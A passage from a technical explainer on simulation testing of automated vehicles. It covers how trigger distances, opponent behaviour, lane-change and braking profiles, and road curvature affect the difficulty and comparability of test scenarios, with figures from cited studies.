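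If the car brakes without delay, going from 30 to 130 km/h multiplies the required deceleration by almost 19 with the distance trigger and by 4.3 with the time trigger. The increase is smaller with the time trigger because the obstacle appears further away when the car is faster. The required deceleration still rises because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the trigger distance grows only in proportion to it. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² after 0.35 s can pass the 30 m test at up to about 69 km/h and the 2 s test at up to about 95 km/h. Above those speeds it will hit the obstacle unless it steers round it.

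To keep the urgency constant, the tester has to calculate the trigger distance from the avoidance condition, as v × τ + v² / (2a). For a required deceleration a of 5 m/s² and a delay τ of 0.35 s, the obstacle should appear at 9.9 m at 30 km/h, 33.6 m at 60 km/h and 143 m at 130 km/h, or 1.2, 2.0 and 4.0 s ahead. If the trigger distance stays at 30 m while the speed varies, the test series mainly varies the difficulty, so more crashes at higher speeds do not show that the system drives worse there.

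Experiments that isolate the effect of trigger distance are hard to find. Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, had vehicles run red lights in front of an automated car in CARLA, with trigger distances of 20, 23, 27 and 30 m. They compared a neural network driving alone with the same network backed by a second planner, which takes over when the network's intended path looks too risky. The second planner reduced collisions by 89% over 160 scenarios, but this figure pools the four distances, so it doesn't show how much trigger distance mattered. A car that brakes without delay for a stationary obstacle would need to decelerate 50% harder if the trigger distance were 20 m instead of 30 m.

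Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, varied the initial distance from 10 to 50 m and the time at which the hazard appears from 0 to 5 s. CARLA's built-in driver collided in 127 of 1,024 runs (12.4%). They discuss the effects of speed and crossing angle but give no collision rate for each distance or time. Their summary of results lists a collision alongside a minimum distance of 30 m, which is impossible in a single run, so the overall rate may also be unreliable.

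### When the automated car slows down first

The calculations so far assume that the automated car arrives at the planned speed. But the car controls its own speed, and a cautious system may slow down before the trigger fires. The danger it meets then depends on its earlier behaviour and may never arise.

For example, a pedestrian might start walking at 1.5 m/s when the car is 30 m away. If the pedestrian starts 1 m from the 2 m wide strip of road that the car will cover, they leave the strip after 2 s. A car at 60 km/h arrives after 1.8 s and hits the pedestrian unless it brakes. A car at 50 km/h arrives after 2.16 s, when the pedestrian has already left the strip, so it would pass the test even without detecting the pedestrian.

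In the cut-in, the outcome depends on the kind of trigger. Suppose the cars start 100 m apart and the tester intends the drift to begin at a gap of 25 m. Any of the triggers in the next table does this if the automated car drives at 100 km/h. The TTC at lane intrusion is then 1.8 s, and the required deceleration is 2.9 m/s². The table shows the results if the system instead sets its speed to 85 km/h from the start, again with a delay of 0.35 s after lane intrusion.

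| Trigger | Gap when the drift begins | TTC at lane intrusion | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC of 3 s | 12.5 m | 1.8 s | 1.4 m/s² |
| Headway of 0.9 s | 21.3 m | 3.9 s | 0.6 m/s² |
| Gap of 25 m | 25.0 m | 4.8 s | 0.5 m/s² |
| Automated car has travelled 250 m | 55.9 m | 12.2 s | 0.2 m/s² |
| 9 s elapsed | 62.5 m | 13.8 s | 0.2 m/s² |

The TTC trigger preserves the intended TTC, but the closing speed has halved, so the required deceleration halves too. With triggers based on position or elapsed time, the event is barely critical. If the system slows to 70 km/h, the gap stops closing and the triggers based on TTC, headway and gap never fire.

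Such a run is hard to score. The system avoided danger by driving carefully, which is what a passenger would want, but the run doesn't show how it handles a close cut-in. Testers could require a minimum speed of, say, 95 km/h and discard runs in which the automated car drives more slowly. That keeps the remaining runs comparable but removes those in which the system was most careful, so the results make it look less safe than it is.

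### Fixed, synchronised and adaptive road users

The simplest approach is to give the other road user a fixed trajectory and accept whatever conflict results. This suits a system that cannot respond before the event, such as an emergency brake that acts only in the last second, because the planned conflict then always occurs.

Synchronisation keeps the meeting point fixed and adjusts the other road user's speed to the automated car's. In OpenSCENARIO's action for this, the tester chooses a point for each vehicle, and the other vehicle adjusts its speed to reach its point when the automated car reaches its own. According to ASAM's *Actions*, the action ends when the other vehicle gets there or can no longer do so, and it is meant to make the situation repeatable despite unpredicted behaviour. At a junction, both points can lie just before the crossing, which leaves the automated car a chance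 to avoid the collision.

Synchronisation makes the two cars reach their target points together by adjusting the other car's speed, which may then differ from the intended test speed. Suppose the automated car is 50 m from its target point at 60 km/h and the other car is 40 m from its own. Both arrive after 3 s if the other car drives at 48 km/h. If the automated car slows to 40 km/h after one second, it needs 3 s more, and the other car has to drop to 32 km/h to arrive with it. The tester can specify a final speed for the other car, and ASAM's *Class SynchronizeAction* also allows a tolerance in metres around each point. However, the other car needs enough road to correct both its timing and its speed.

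With continuous adaptation, the other road user keeps adjusting until it collides with the automated car or can no longer do so. The automated car can escape only by a real evasive manoeuvre, because if it slows down slightly, the other road user does too.

Another solution is to specify the situation and leave the timing to software, as in OpenSCENARIO DSL, a sister language that ASAM (2026) last updated in March. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) describe an overtaking manoeuvre in which one car has to start 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane and finish 5 to 10 m ahead of it. Their program searches for motions that satisfy these constraints, so the tester never writes a trigger, and then checks each simulated run against them. But if the automated car behaves unexpectedly and a run fails the check, the tester again has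 to decide whether to discard that run.

### An experiment with 435,456 runs

Glasmacher and colleagues compared all three approaches in the crossroads study described earlier, with constant speed as the fixed trajectory. The other road user always kept to the same path, so only its speed could change. They modelled the junction on a real one from a set of drone recordings in Germany and ran the simulation in CARLOS, a platform based on CARLA.

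Both vehicles started at 3 to 20 m/s (11 to 72 km/h). The simulation placed them to reach the conflict area after a set time of 0.3 to 5.0 s, which the paper calls the pre-crash time. The priority level described which would arrive first and by how much. If neither changed speed, they would collide at levels between −1 and 1 and just miss at −1.5 or 1.5. The synchronised road user stopped adjusting 0 to 2 s before the conflict and could accelerate or brake at up to 9.81 m/s². The limit for the adaptive road user varied from 1.0 to 9.81 m/s².

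This gave 6,804 concrete scenarios at constant speed, 20,412 with synchronisation and 27,216 with adaptation. Each of them ran against eight systems, which were four kinds of response in two versions:

- one did not react at all;
- one braked at 9.81 m/s² when the TTC fell below 1 s or the distance became very short;
- one accelerated or braked gently, at 2 m/s², to pass before or after the other road user;
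- one combined the emergency brake with the gentle response.

One version of each kept its speed on the approach, and the other slowed to 3 m/s.

As expected, the constant-speed road user collided with the system that did not react at every priority level between −1 and 1, and at neither −1.5 nor 1.5. Synchronisation reduced crashes for the systems with an emergency brake mainly because it turned glancing conflicts into central ones, which the brake detected more easily. Some synchronised road users also stopped adjusting so early that the automated car had time to drive out of the conflict.

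A system could avoid colliding with the adaptive road user only by stopping before the conflict area or when the starting conditions made a collision impossible. Even so, the synchronised road user caused more crashes than the adaptive one when the system did not react. Glasmacher and colleagues attribute this to the synchronised road user's stronger accelerations. This difference must also affect the other comparisons between the two road users, because they differed in acceleration as well as reactivity. Few ordinary cars could match the upper limit of 9.81 m/s², which means reaching 100 km/h from rest in 2.8 s.

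Crash severity did not follow the number of crashes. Impacts were hardest when the other road user drove at constant speed. Synchronisation and adaptation produced similar impact speeds against the gentle system but clearly different ones against the emergency brake.

The results also depended on the pre-crash time. When it was close to zero, all the combinations gave similar results because there was no time to react. As it increased, the results diverged and in some cases later converged again, sooner for the emergency brake than for the gentle system. A long pre-crash time gives a system time to respond but also lets the vehicles drift away from the conflict the tester intended. Glasmacher and colleagues recommend making the scenario long enough for a reaction but no longer than needed to see the effect of interest.

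They also advise against comparing results from two test programmes without knowing how each described its road users, and against transferring even relative improvements from one to the other. A system that halves crashes against a constant-speed opponent may not do so against an adaptive one. They expect the effects to occur in other scenarios too, possibly in a different form. That seems plausible for junctions, but in a cut-in the other driver also chooses when to move sideways, which their experiment did not vary.

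To choose an approach, they advise first checking whether the automated car can react to the other road user. If it cannot, a predefined motion for the other road user is enough. If the test is meant to find situations in which the system fails, the other road user should try to provoke a collision until the end. If it is meant to reproduce normal traffic, a provoking opponent and a fixed trajectory may both be unsuitable, and the tester needs a model of how people behave.

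### How realistic the other road user has to be

An opponent that adapts until the last moment behaves like someone trying to cause a crash. Real drivers who see a collision coming usually brake. Collisions with such an opponent are therefore weak evidence of how often the system would crash on the road, and no driver could have prevented some of them.

The share of avoidable collisions can vary widely. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) describes a method of using language models to write CARLA scenarios that end in a collision. By the study's own measure, CARLA's built-in driver could have avoided about 40% of the collisions in one set-up and 80% in another. For a driver trained by machine learning, the figure was 84% in the first set-up. In the 40% case, more than half of the collisions were therefore useless for finding faults in the system. A tester who provokes collisions has to check whether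 each one was avoidable, for example by calculating the deceleration required when the hazard appeared.

Fixed trajectories are unrealistic in the opposite direction, because the other road user never avoids anything. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned recorded drives into simulations and compared replayed traffic with reactive traffic. Its reactive vehicles follow the recorded path and speed until something blocks them, then brake according to a standard car-following model. Replaying the recording inflated the collision rate but under-counted the collisions that the automated car caused. Some of the extra collisions probably occur because a replayed car cannot slow down when the automated car drives more slowly than the recorded one did, and so hits it from behind. A tester who counts only total collisions would blame the system for these crashes.

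In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, the default pedestrian in the CARLA simulator hardly responded to the approaching car, and in several runs it stood still after a collision or a very near miss. A pedestrian model based on human behaviour produced more varied and realistic encounters.

Li and colleagues replace the fixed trigger for pedestrians with a probability. A simulated pedestrian near the kerb steps out within the next Δt seconds with probability 1 − exp(−λ × Δt). If λ is 0.5 per second, the chance of stepping out within one second is 39%. λ depends on the gap to the most critical approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is giving way, how long the pedestrian has waited, whether there is a marked crossing, the distance to the kerb and the walking speed. A car that slows down therefore changes the probability that the pedestrian steps out,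 as well as the time available.

This makes the trigger harder to control, since two runs with the same starting values can produce different encounters, and a tester needs many runs to estimate how often the system fails. The model is also weakest in describing how pedestrians respond when a car gives way, which matters most for a cautious system. Li and colleagues fitted most of the factors to recordings of pedestrians, but few vehicles in the recordings gave way, so they had to assume the strength of this response.

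## Manoeuvre durations and motion profiles

Once triggered, the other road user's manoeuvre takes several seconds, and the automated car can respond only to the part that has already happened. The hazard therefore becomes visible over the duration of the manoeuvre. The motion profile, meaning how speed and position change during the manoeuvre, determines how much of the hazard is visible early.

### Lateral speed and warning time

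In a lane 3.5 m wide (the running example uses 3.6 m), a lane change at constant lateral speed takes 7 s at 0.5 m/s, 3.5 s at 1.0 m/s and 2.3 s at 1.5 m/s.

Only part of that time serves as a warning. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of the lane has to move 1.15 m to reach lane intrusion, ignoring the width of the marking. The start of this movement gives little warning, because drivers constantly wander within their lanes. Annex 3 of the United Nations regulation puts normal wandering at 0.375 m. If the movement counts as noticeable from that point, the car has 0.775 m left to move before lane intrusion, which takes 1.55, 0.78 or 0.52 s at the three speeds.

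The regulation's reference driver starts braking 1.15 s after the noticeable point. At a lateral speed of 0.5 m/s, braking starts 0.40 s before lane intrusion. At 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, it starts 0.37 s and 0.63 s after intrusion, respectively. The next table applies these times to the example's closing speed of 30 km/h and gives the required deceleration for a 15 m gap at lane intrusion and for a 25 m gap when the drift begins.

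| Lateral speed | Whole lane change | Warning before lane intrusion | Human starts to brake | Deceleration, 15 m at lane intrusion | Deceleration, 25 m at start of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 7.0 s | 1.55 s | 0.40 s before | 1.9 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² |
| 1.0 m/s | 3.5 s | 0.78 s | 0.37 s after | 2.9 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.3 s | 0.52 s | 0.63 s after | 3.6 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² |

The last two columns show opposite effects of lateral speed. A faster lane change is harder when the gap at lane intrusion is fixed, because the driver has less warning, but easier when the trigger distance is fixed. The car ahead needs 0.75 s to move the first 0.375 m at 0.5 m/s but only 0.25 s at 1.5 m/s, and the gap keeps closing in the meantime. A tester who varies the lateral speed and leaves the trigger at 25 m therefore makes the quick cut-ins easier, probably without meaning to.

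The warning has a larger effect at higher closing speeds. If the cars close at 72 km/h with the same TTC of 1.8 s at lane intrusion, the three lateral speeds require decelerations of 4.5, 7.0 and 8.6 m/s², from slowest to fastest. The lowest is firm braking, and the highest is more than many cars can achieve even on a dry road.

The reference driver also brakes only if the TTC is below 2 s. In the slowest case, with 15 m at lane intrusion, the TTC is still 2.2 s when the driver has finished reacting, so braking starts 0.2 s later and requires a deceleration of 2.1 m/s² instead of 1.9 m/s². This assumes that the reaction time runs from the start of the sideways movement, as Annex 3 specifies. If it ran only from the moment both conditions held, braking in the 15 m column would start 0.95 s after lane intrusion at all three lateral speeds and require 4.9 m/s².

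### Smooth lane changes

The lateral speed of a real driver's car rises to a peak and falls again, and a simple formula for this is

lateral speed = (W / T) × (1 − cos(2πt / T))

where W is the lane width, T the duration and t the time since the start. The mean speed is W / T and the peak is twice that, so a smooth lane change lasting 7 s has a mean of 0.5 m/s and a peak of 1.0 m/s. The car has moved 0.375 m after 1.9 s and reaches lane intrusion after 2.9 s, which gives a warning of about 1.0 s. A tester who describes this lane change by its mean speed gives the system 1.55 s of warning, and one who describes it by its peak speed gives 0.78 s. The regulation's parameter table lists a single lateral velocity, Vy, without specifying which of the two it is.

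Some recorded lane changes follow almost this shape. Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, tested five cars with assisted lane changing, in which the system steers and the driver supervises, on a motorway near Nashville in the autumn of 2024. They identified 692 lane changes, some assisted and some manual. Each system repeated nearly the same curve of lateral speed at any forward speed, while the human drivers' curves varied much more. Two half-cosines of different widths, one for the rise and one for the fall, fitted the assisted lane changes well:

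| Car | Peak lateral speed | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 m/s | 3.6 s | 4.7 s |
| B | 0.77 m/s | 4.2 s | 5.9 s |
| C | 0.91 m/s | 3.4 s | 4.6 s |
| D | 1.34 m/s | 2.6 s | 3.0 s |
| E | 0.87 m/s | 3.5 s | 5.4 s |

Every car's sideways speed takes longer to fall than to rise, so the car settles gently into the new lane. The area under each speed curve is the distance the car moves sideways, which is between 3.6 and 3.9 m, about the width of one American motorway lane.

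The human drivers reached higher peak speeds than four of the five systems, yet their lane changes took longer on average than those they requested from the system. Peak speed therefore does not determine duration, and a test description that gives only one leaves the other unspecified. Mattas and colleagues report that lane changes took about 5 s for car D and 7 s or more for the other systems, whereas the fitted curves last 5.6 s for car D and 8.0 to 10.0 s for the others. The difference probably comes from the slow start and end of the curve, where it is hard to tell a lane change from ordinary wandering.

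### How long lane changes take on real roads

The slow ends also complicate the published durations. Most of these durations come from highD, a set of drone recordings described in *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018). The drones filmed 420 m stretches of motorway at six places near Cologne and recorded about 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours.

Two studies of these recordings found different average lane-change durations. Li, Li and Ni (2021), in *Exploration of lane-changing duration for heavy vehicles and passenger cars*, found a mean of 5.7 s for cars. Li, Yang and Pan (2021), in *In-depth Analysis of Durations of Discretionary Lane Changes on Freeway*, found about 7.7 s. The second study covered only lane changes that drivers made by choice at one of the six places, which may explain part of the difference. Both studies used sideways movement to locate the start and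 end of a lane change, but the first combined lateral speed with acceleration and position because the recorded lateral speed always fluctuates around zero.

Small differences in such rules change the measured duration considerably. *Why Studying Cut-ins?* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which also uses highD, uses a lateral speed of 0.15 m/s to detect the start of a lane change and 0.1 m/s to detect the end, with further conditions on how long the speed must rise or stay low. Used as plain cut-offs, these two values would shorten the smooth 7 s lane change to 5.4 s. This 1.6 s reduction is almost as large as the difference between the two averages.

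American recordings give shorter times. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, measured how long a car occupies both lanes, from when one side crosses the boundary until the other side does. They chose this definition because it is unambiguous, but described the resulting time as a lower bound and considered 5 to 6 s more realistic for the whole manoeuvre. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) gives mean times of 4.3 s on highways and 2.0 s on local roads in Michigan.

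| Recordings | Vehicles | Mean | Standard deviation | Shortest and longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD, Li, Li and Ni | 7,674 cars | 5.70 s | 1.36 s | 2.95 to 12.90 s |
| | 746 heavy vehicles | 6.20 s | 1.20 s | 3.00 to 10.25 s |
| highD, one place, Li, Yang and Pan | 1,355 cars moving left | 7.57 s | 1.60 s | 3.56 to 15.12 s |
| | 1,550 cars moving right | 7.79 s | 1.63 s | 4.32 to 21.60 s |
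| California, both lanes occupied, Thiemann and colleagues | 1,105 vehicles | 4.01 s | 2.31 s | not given |

The highD averages may be slightly too low because Li, Li and Ni kept only complete lane changes. A car at 30 m/s crosses the filmed stretch in 14 s, so the slowest lane changes were the most likely to be excluded.

A narrow definition of a cut-in can give a very short duration. In an extreme case, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, report a median of 0.60 s for cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars, measured from when the other car crosses into the lane until it settles in the middle. Their detector discarded anything under 0.5 s, so the median lies just above the cut-off. Their distances also need care, because the median smallest distance during the manoeuvre (12.1 m) is larger than the median gap on entry (7.6 m), and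 a minimum cannot exceed any of the values it covers.

The duration of a lane change again depends on whether the tester treats the specified lateral speed as a mean or a peak. If 1.5 m/s is the mean, the lane change takes 2.3 s, quicker than any of the 7,674 cars that Li, Li and Ni measured. If it is the peak of a smooth curve, the lane change takes 4.7 s, and nearly a quarter of those cars were at least that quick. The running example, at a constant 1 m/s, takes 3.6 s, which is rare but within the observed range.

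Duration also varies with traffic conditions. Li, Yang and Pan found that lane changes to the right took 8.7 s on average at speeds below 20 m/s and 7.3 s at 35 m/s or more. Li, Li and Ni fitted a model in which a car's lane change becomes 17% longer with each extra second of headway and 0.4% shorter with each extra metre of distance to the car ahead. Headway and distance increase together, so the net effect is smaller than 17%. At 29 m/s, the average speed in their data, an extra second of headway adds 29 m of distance, and the net increase is only 4 or 5%. For heavy vehicles, only speed had a clear effect.

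### Speed changes while cutting in

Constant forward speed is another simplification, and it can understate urgency. If the car in the example slows at 1 m/s² from lane intrusion instead of holding 70 km/h, the required deceleration after a delay of 0.35 s rises from 2.9 to 4.1 m/s². Slowing at 1 m/s² is roughly what happens when a driver lifts off the accelerator.

Drivers who cut in adjust their speed. Lu and colleagues compared cut-ins with other lane changes, defining a cut-in as a lane change with a gap of at most 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 m to the car behind. They counted 458 cut-ins at the 10 m limit and 1,395 at the 30 m limit. From four seconds before the sideways movement began until one second after, cars cutting in within 30 m changed speed by 1.02 m/s in total, against 0.79 m/s for the others. The difference is statistically significant but small. In the two seconds after crossing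 the marking, cars that had cut in within 10 m spent 33% of the time accelerating, against 49% for the others. In these short cut-ins, the driver ahead therefore does less to help the car behind than in an average lane change.

Sometimes the change in speed creates the hazard. In 91.4% of the 706 cut-ins that Alhuraish and colleagues found ahead of Waymo's cars, the gap was not closing when the other car entered the lane. In one event they replay, the other car started 12 m ahead and was moving faster than the Waymo car. It then braked while merging, and 2.5 s after the lane change began it was 5 m ahead, with the Waymo car closing at 4.4 m/s and a TTC of 1.1 s. A test that kept both cars at their initial speeds would show a growing gap and no danger.

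### Braking profiles

A braking car ahead also reveals the hazard gradually, and its braking has a strength, a rate of build-up and a length. All three affect the following car. Take again the two cars 15 m apart at 100 km/h, and let the one ahead brake at 6 m/s² without any build-up. If the following car starts to brake 0.35 s later, it needs:

- 1.1 m/s² if the car ahead brakes for 1 s and then holds its speed;
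- 3.2 m/s² if it brakes for 2 s;
- 4.5 m/s² if it brakes for 3 s;
- 5.5 m/s² if it brakes to a standstill, which takes 4.6 s.

A test that specifies only "braking at 6 m/s²" could therefore be gentle or severe.

How quickly the car ahead builds up its deceleration also matters. If it takes 2 s to reach 6 m/s², at a constant 3 m/s³, it needs 91 m to stop instead of 64 m. The following car then has to brake at 4.0 m/s² instead of 5.5 m/s², if it starts 0.35 s after the first sign of braking. A system that waits for the TTC to fall below 2 s gains almost nothing from the slower build-up. The TTC reaches 2 s after 1.0 s with immediate braking and after 1.9 s with the slow build-up, but the gap and closing speed are nearly the same at that point. A slow build-up therefore distinguishes systems that react to early signs, such as brake lights or a small loss of speed, from those that react only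 to an imminent collision.

Scenario descriptions rarely include a build-up of deceleration. They usually use a linear profile, in which deceleration is constant. The alternative is a sinusoidal profile, in which speed follows half a cosine wave, falling slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. For the same loss of speed in the same time, the peak deceleration of the sinusoidal profile is π/2 times the constant value of the linear one, or 57% higher. After a quarter of the time, a car has completed 25% of its speed loss under the linear profile and 15% under the sinusoidal one.

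The shape of the deceleration profile can decide whether a simulated driver responds. The regulation's reference driver starts reacting when the car ahead brakes harder than 5 m/s². A car that slows evenly at 4 m/s² stays below that threshold, but one that loses the same speed in the same time along a sinusoidal speed curve exceeds it, peaking at 6.3 m/s².

*The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) converts highD recordings into simulation files for the scenario types in the UN regulation. It describes braking by its duration, the final speed and the distance that triggers it. For a given initial speed, the duration and final speed determine the deceleration. Slowing from 100 to 60 km/h in 3 s means 3.7 m/s², and stopping from 100 km/h in 3 s means 9.3 m/s², so a tester who varies final speed and duration independently can easily specify braking that few cars can achieve.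 Tenbrock and colleagues also note that no car in highD brakes to a standstill, although the regulation mentions this case, so any test of braking profiles on these recordings leaves out the most severe kind.

### Reducing a motion curve to a few numbers

Recordings can determine the shape of a motion profile, which avoids having to choose between linear and sinusoidal profiles. *Scenario parameter generation method and scenario representativeness metric* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) starts with a full description of each event. For a braking car, this consists of 53 numbers: its acceleration at 50 moments, the duration, the initial speed and the time gap to the car behind. A cut-in takes 103 numbers because both speed and lateral position change over time.

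A standard technique from linear algebra, singular value decomposition, then finds the average event and a set of typical deviations from it, ordered by how much of the variation between events each one accounts for. Every recorded event is approximately

average event + c₁ × deviation 1 + c₂ × deviation 2 + …

and the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on become the new parameters. Keeping only the first few smooths the curve and drops its finer details.

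The recordings covered 63 hours of driving by 20 people and contained 1,150 braking events and 289 cut-ins. Four parameters accounted for 90% of the variation among the braking events and 94% of that among the cut-ins. To decide how many to keep, de Gelder and colleagues generated 10,000 new events and scored them by their distance from recorded events that they had held back, with a penalty for copying the events used to build the method. Lower scores are better, and the best came with four parameters for braking and three for cut-ins. The four-parameter description of braking scored 0.84, and a fixed sinusoidal profile scored at least 2.31. For cut-ins the scores were 1.30 and at least 1.67.

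The new parameters are harder to interpret than a speed or a gap. Raising the first braking parameter by one shortens the event by 1.5 s, lowers the initial speed by 15 km/h, lengthens the time gap by 0.28 s and changes the shape of the braking. A test engineer cannot ask a driver on a track for "0.5 of parameter 1", but can enter that value in a simulator.

Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022), in *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data*, kept physical parameters but used more of them than Tenbrock, König and colleagues, who describe the cutting-in car only at the start and end of the scenario. Karunakaran and colleagues also include its speed, distance travelled and time at the start and end of the lane change. This doubles the number of parameters for a cut-in from nine to 18.

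They rebuilt two recorded cut-ins in a simulator, using both the two-point and the four-point description, and measured the typical error in the other car's position. Along the road, using four points instead of two reduced the error from 4.95 to 0.82 m in one cut-in and from 5.72 to 3.92 m in the other. Across the road, two points were as good as four in the first cut-in, with errors of 0.15 and 0.16 m. The simpler description therefore mainly gets the forward motion wrong. An error of 5 m is a third of the gap in the running example, or 0.6 s of TTC. But two cut-ins are very few, and the second improved much less than the first because that lane change took longer and the simulated speed did not match the real one.

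### Do the simplifications change test results?

Closeness to the recorded path matters to a tester only if it affects whether the system passes. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) tested whether it does by simulating recorded events from highD and simplified versions of the same events, then comparing whether the system passed.

They treated each of the more than 100,000 vehicles as the vehicle under test and searched for the regulation's three types of event. Of 2,992 cut-ins, they kept the 362 in which the car cutting in drove at less than 95% of the speed of the vehicle under test and the headway was below 2 s. Of 3,069 cut-outs, they kept the 819 that revealed a vehicle slower than the one under test. Of 20,351 events with a braking car ahead, they kept the 482 in which the deceleration exceeded 2 m/s². Since nobody in the recordings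 had come near a collision, they ran each event at ten initial headways, from 2.0 s to 0.2 s, while the other cars moved as recorded.

Four driver models took the place of the automated system. One brakes according to the regulation's cut-in rule, and another is the regulation's reference driver. The others are Mobileye's RSS and the fuzzy-logic model that the Joint Research Centre's researchers recommend. A run failed the first criterion if the cars collided, the second if the TTC fell to 1 s, and the third if the brake threat number reached 0.8. The collisions in runs that used the recorded motion were as follows.

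| Driver model | Cut-in (3,620 runs) | Cut-out (8,190 runs) | Braking car ahead (4,820 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in rule | 349 (9.6%) | 195 (2.4%) | 2,202 (45.7%) |
| Reference driver | 538 (14.9%) | 65 (0.8%) | 1,303 (27.0%) |
| RSS | 266 (7.3%) | 21 (0.3%) | 6 (0.1%) |
| Fuzzy logic | 387 (10.7%) | 23 (0.3%) | 15 (0.3%) |

The first two models crash so often behind a braking car because they react only once TTC is low and do not account for the deceleration of the car ahead. The percentages come from harsh tests, many with headways that no careful driver would keep, and in some of the cut-in collisions another car drives into the side of the vehicle under test.

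For each simplified description, de Gelder and Op den Camp then counted three outcomes. A run that fails with both the recorded and the simplified motion is a true positive. One that fails only with the recorded motion is a false negative, a failure that the simplified test misses. One that fails only with the simplified motion is a false positive, or false alarm. From these counts follow

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

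precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

Suppose 100 runs fail with the recorded motion, and the simplified version reproduces 80 of these failures and adds 40 others. Recall is then 0.80, precision is 0.67 and the F1 score is 0.73, where a score of 1 would mean that both versions fail in exactly the same runs.

**Cut-ins.** Adding a constant acceleration for the car cutting in improved the scores of the description closest to the regulation's, which has constant forward speeds and a constant lateral speed. Leaving out the lateral speed, so that the car changes lanes instantly, generally made the scores much worse. It caused many false alarms because the driver gets no warning and has to brake harder. In the example, with a gap of 15 m at lane intrusion and a drift of 1 m/s, the regulation's human driver has to brake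 at 2.9 m/s². If the car changes lanes instantly, the whole 1.15 s delay comes after lane intrusion, and the same driver has to brake at 6.4 m/s².

The cut-in rule was the exception. Under the TTC and brake threat criteria, it depends so strongly on the lead car's acceleration that the two descriptions that include acceleration did best, even when the lane change was instantaneous. In general, four or five parameters from the decomposition method scored highest.

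**Cut-outs** had lower and more varied scores. For the cut-in rule and the reference driver, only the two descriptions with explicit accelerations did well, because small differences in acceleration changed the outcome. For RSS and fuzzy logic, constant speeds with an instantaneous lane change scored almost zero, because the simplified runs missed nearly all the failures. Three or five derived parameters were also too few for cut-outs, perhaps because the method has to describe the motion of two other cars.

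The scores for cut-outs are also based on few collisions. RSS collided in 21 of 8,190 runs, so each collision that a simplified version misses lowers recall by almost five percentage points.

**Braking.** The linear and sinusoidal profiles both did poorly, mainly because they missed failures. They probably missed them because they spread the braking over the whole event. A driver who slows at 1 m/s² for 3 s and then brakes at 6 m/s² for 1 s has a mean deceleration of 2.25 m/s², and neither profile reproduces the hard braking in the last second. Derived parameters improved the scores considerably, and using five of them gave the best result in every case.

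Every description of braking scored a perfect 1 for the cut-in rule under the TTC and brake threat criteria, but these scores mean little because the rule failed 4,819 of the 4,820 recorded runs under each criterion. Any description that made it fail every run would look perfect.

The study plots the F1 scores without listing them, so the ranking of the descriptions is clearer than the size of the differences between them. The derived parameters may also have had an advantage, as they apparently came from the same recordings on which they were evaluated. All four systems were driver models that only brake. A real system can also steer, and its sensors could be sensitive to details of the motion that none of the models use.

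De Gelder and Op den Camp accept that a simpler description may sometimes be preferable to one with a higher F1 score. The more parameters a description has, the harder it is to estimate accurately from a given amount of data how often each combination occurs, and to cover all the combinations with tests. With ten values for each parameter, three parameters give 1,000 combinations, five give 100,000 and seven give 10 million. De Gelder and Op den Camp also mention that a tester concerned only with safety could look at recall alone and tolerate false alarms, but would then fail systems that are safe.

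In their comparison, the best description depended on the system and the criterion, but a tester has to choose one before knowing how the system behaves. Replaying some of the recorded events alongside the simplified ones, as they suggest, would show whether the choice still suits the system. They also recommend amending the UN regulation so that anyone who uses a simplified description has to justify it for the system, the type of scenario and the measure in question. Nobody seems to have repeated their comparison with other recordings or with a production system, so it is unclear whether four or five parameters would be enough outside German motorways.

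## Road curvature

All the calculations so far are for a straight road. On a bend, a cut-in with the same speeds, gap and TTC leaves the automated car with less grip for braking and a shorter view ahead, and it may struggle to tell which lane the other car is in.

### Radius, curvature and transition curves

The radius R of a bend is the radius of the circle it follows, and the bend's curvature is 1/R. A bend with a 500 m radius has a curvature of 0.002 per metre. Curvature is often more convenient, because a straight road has a curvature of zero but an infinite radius. A car can also calculate the curvature of its own path by dividing its yaw rate (how fast it turns, in radians per second) by its speed.

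If a straight met a 500 m arc directly, the driver would have to turn the steering wheel to its new position in an instant. Road designers therefore usually put a transition curve between the two, typically a clothoid, whose curvature rises in proportion to the distance s travelled along it:

curvature = s / (R × L)

Here L is the length of the clothoid. On a 100 m clothoid leading into a 500 m bend, a car at 130 km/h has 2.8 s to turn the wheel.

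The transition also affects how quickly a steering mistake becomes dangerous. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.6 m lane, misses the start of the bend and drives straight on. Without a transition, the lane shifts sideways by d² / (2R) over d metres, so the car reaches the marking after 30 m, or 0.83 s at 130 km/h. With the clothoid, the lane shifts by only d³ / (6 × R × L), and the car reaches the marking after 65 m, or 1.8 s. A test description that gives only the radius therefore leaves the available time uncertain by a factor of two.

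### Lateral acceleration

To follow a bend, a car has to accelerate towards the inside of it:

lateral acceleration = speed² / R

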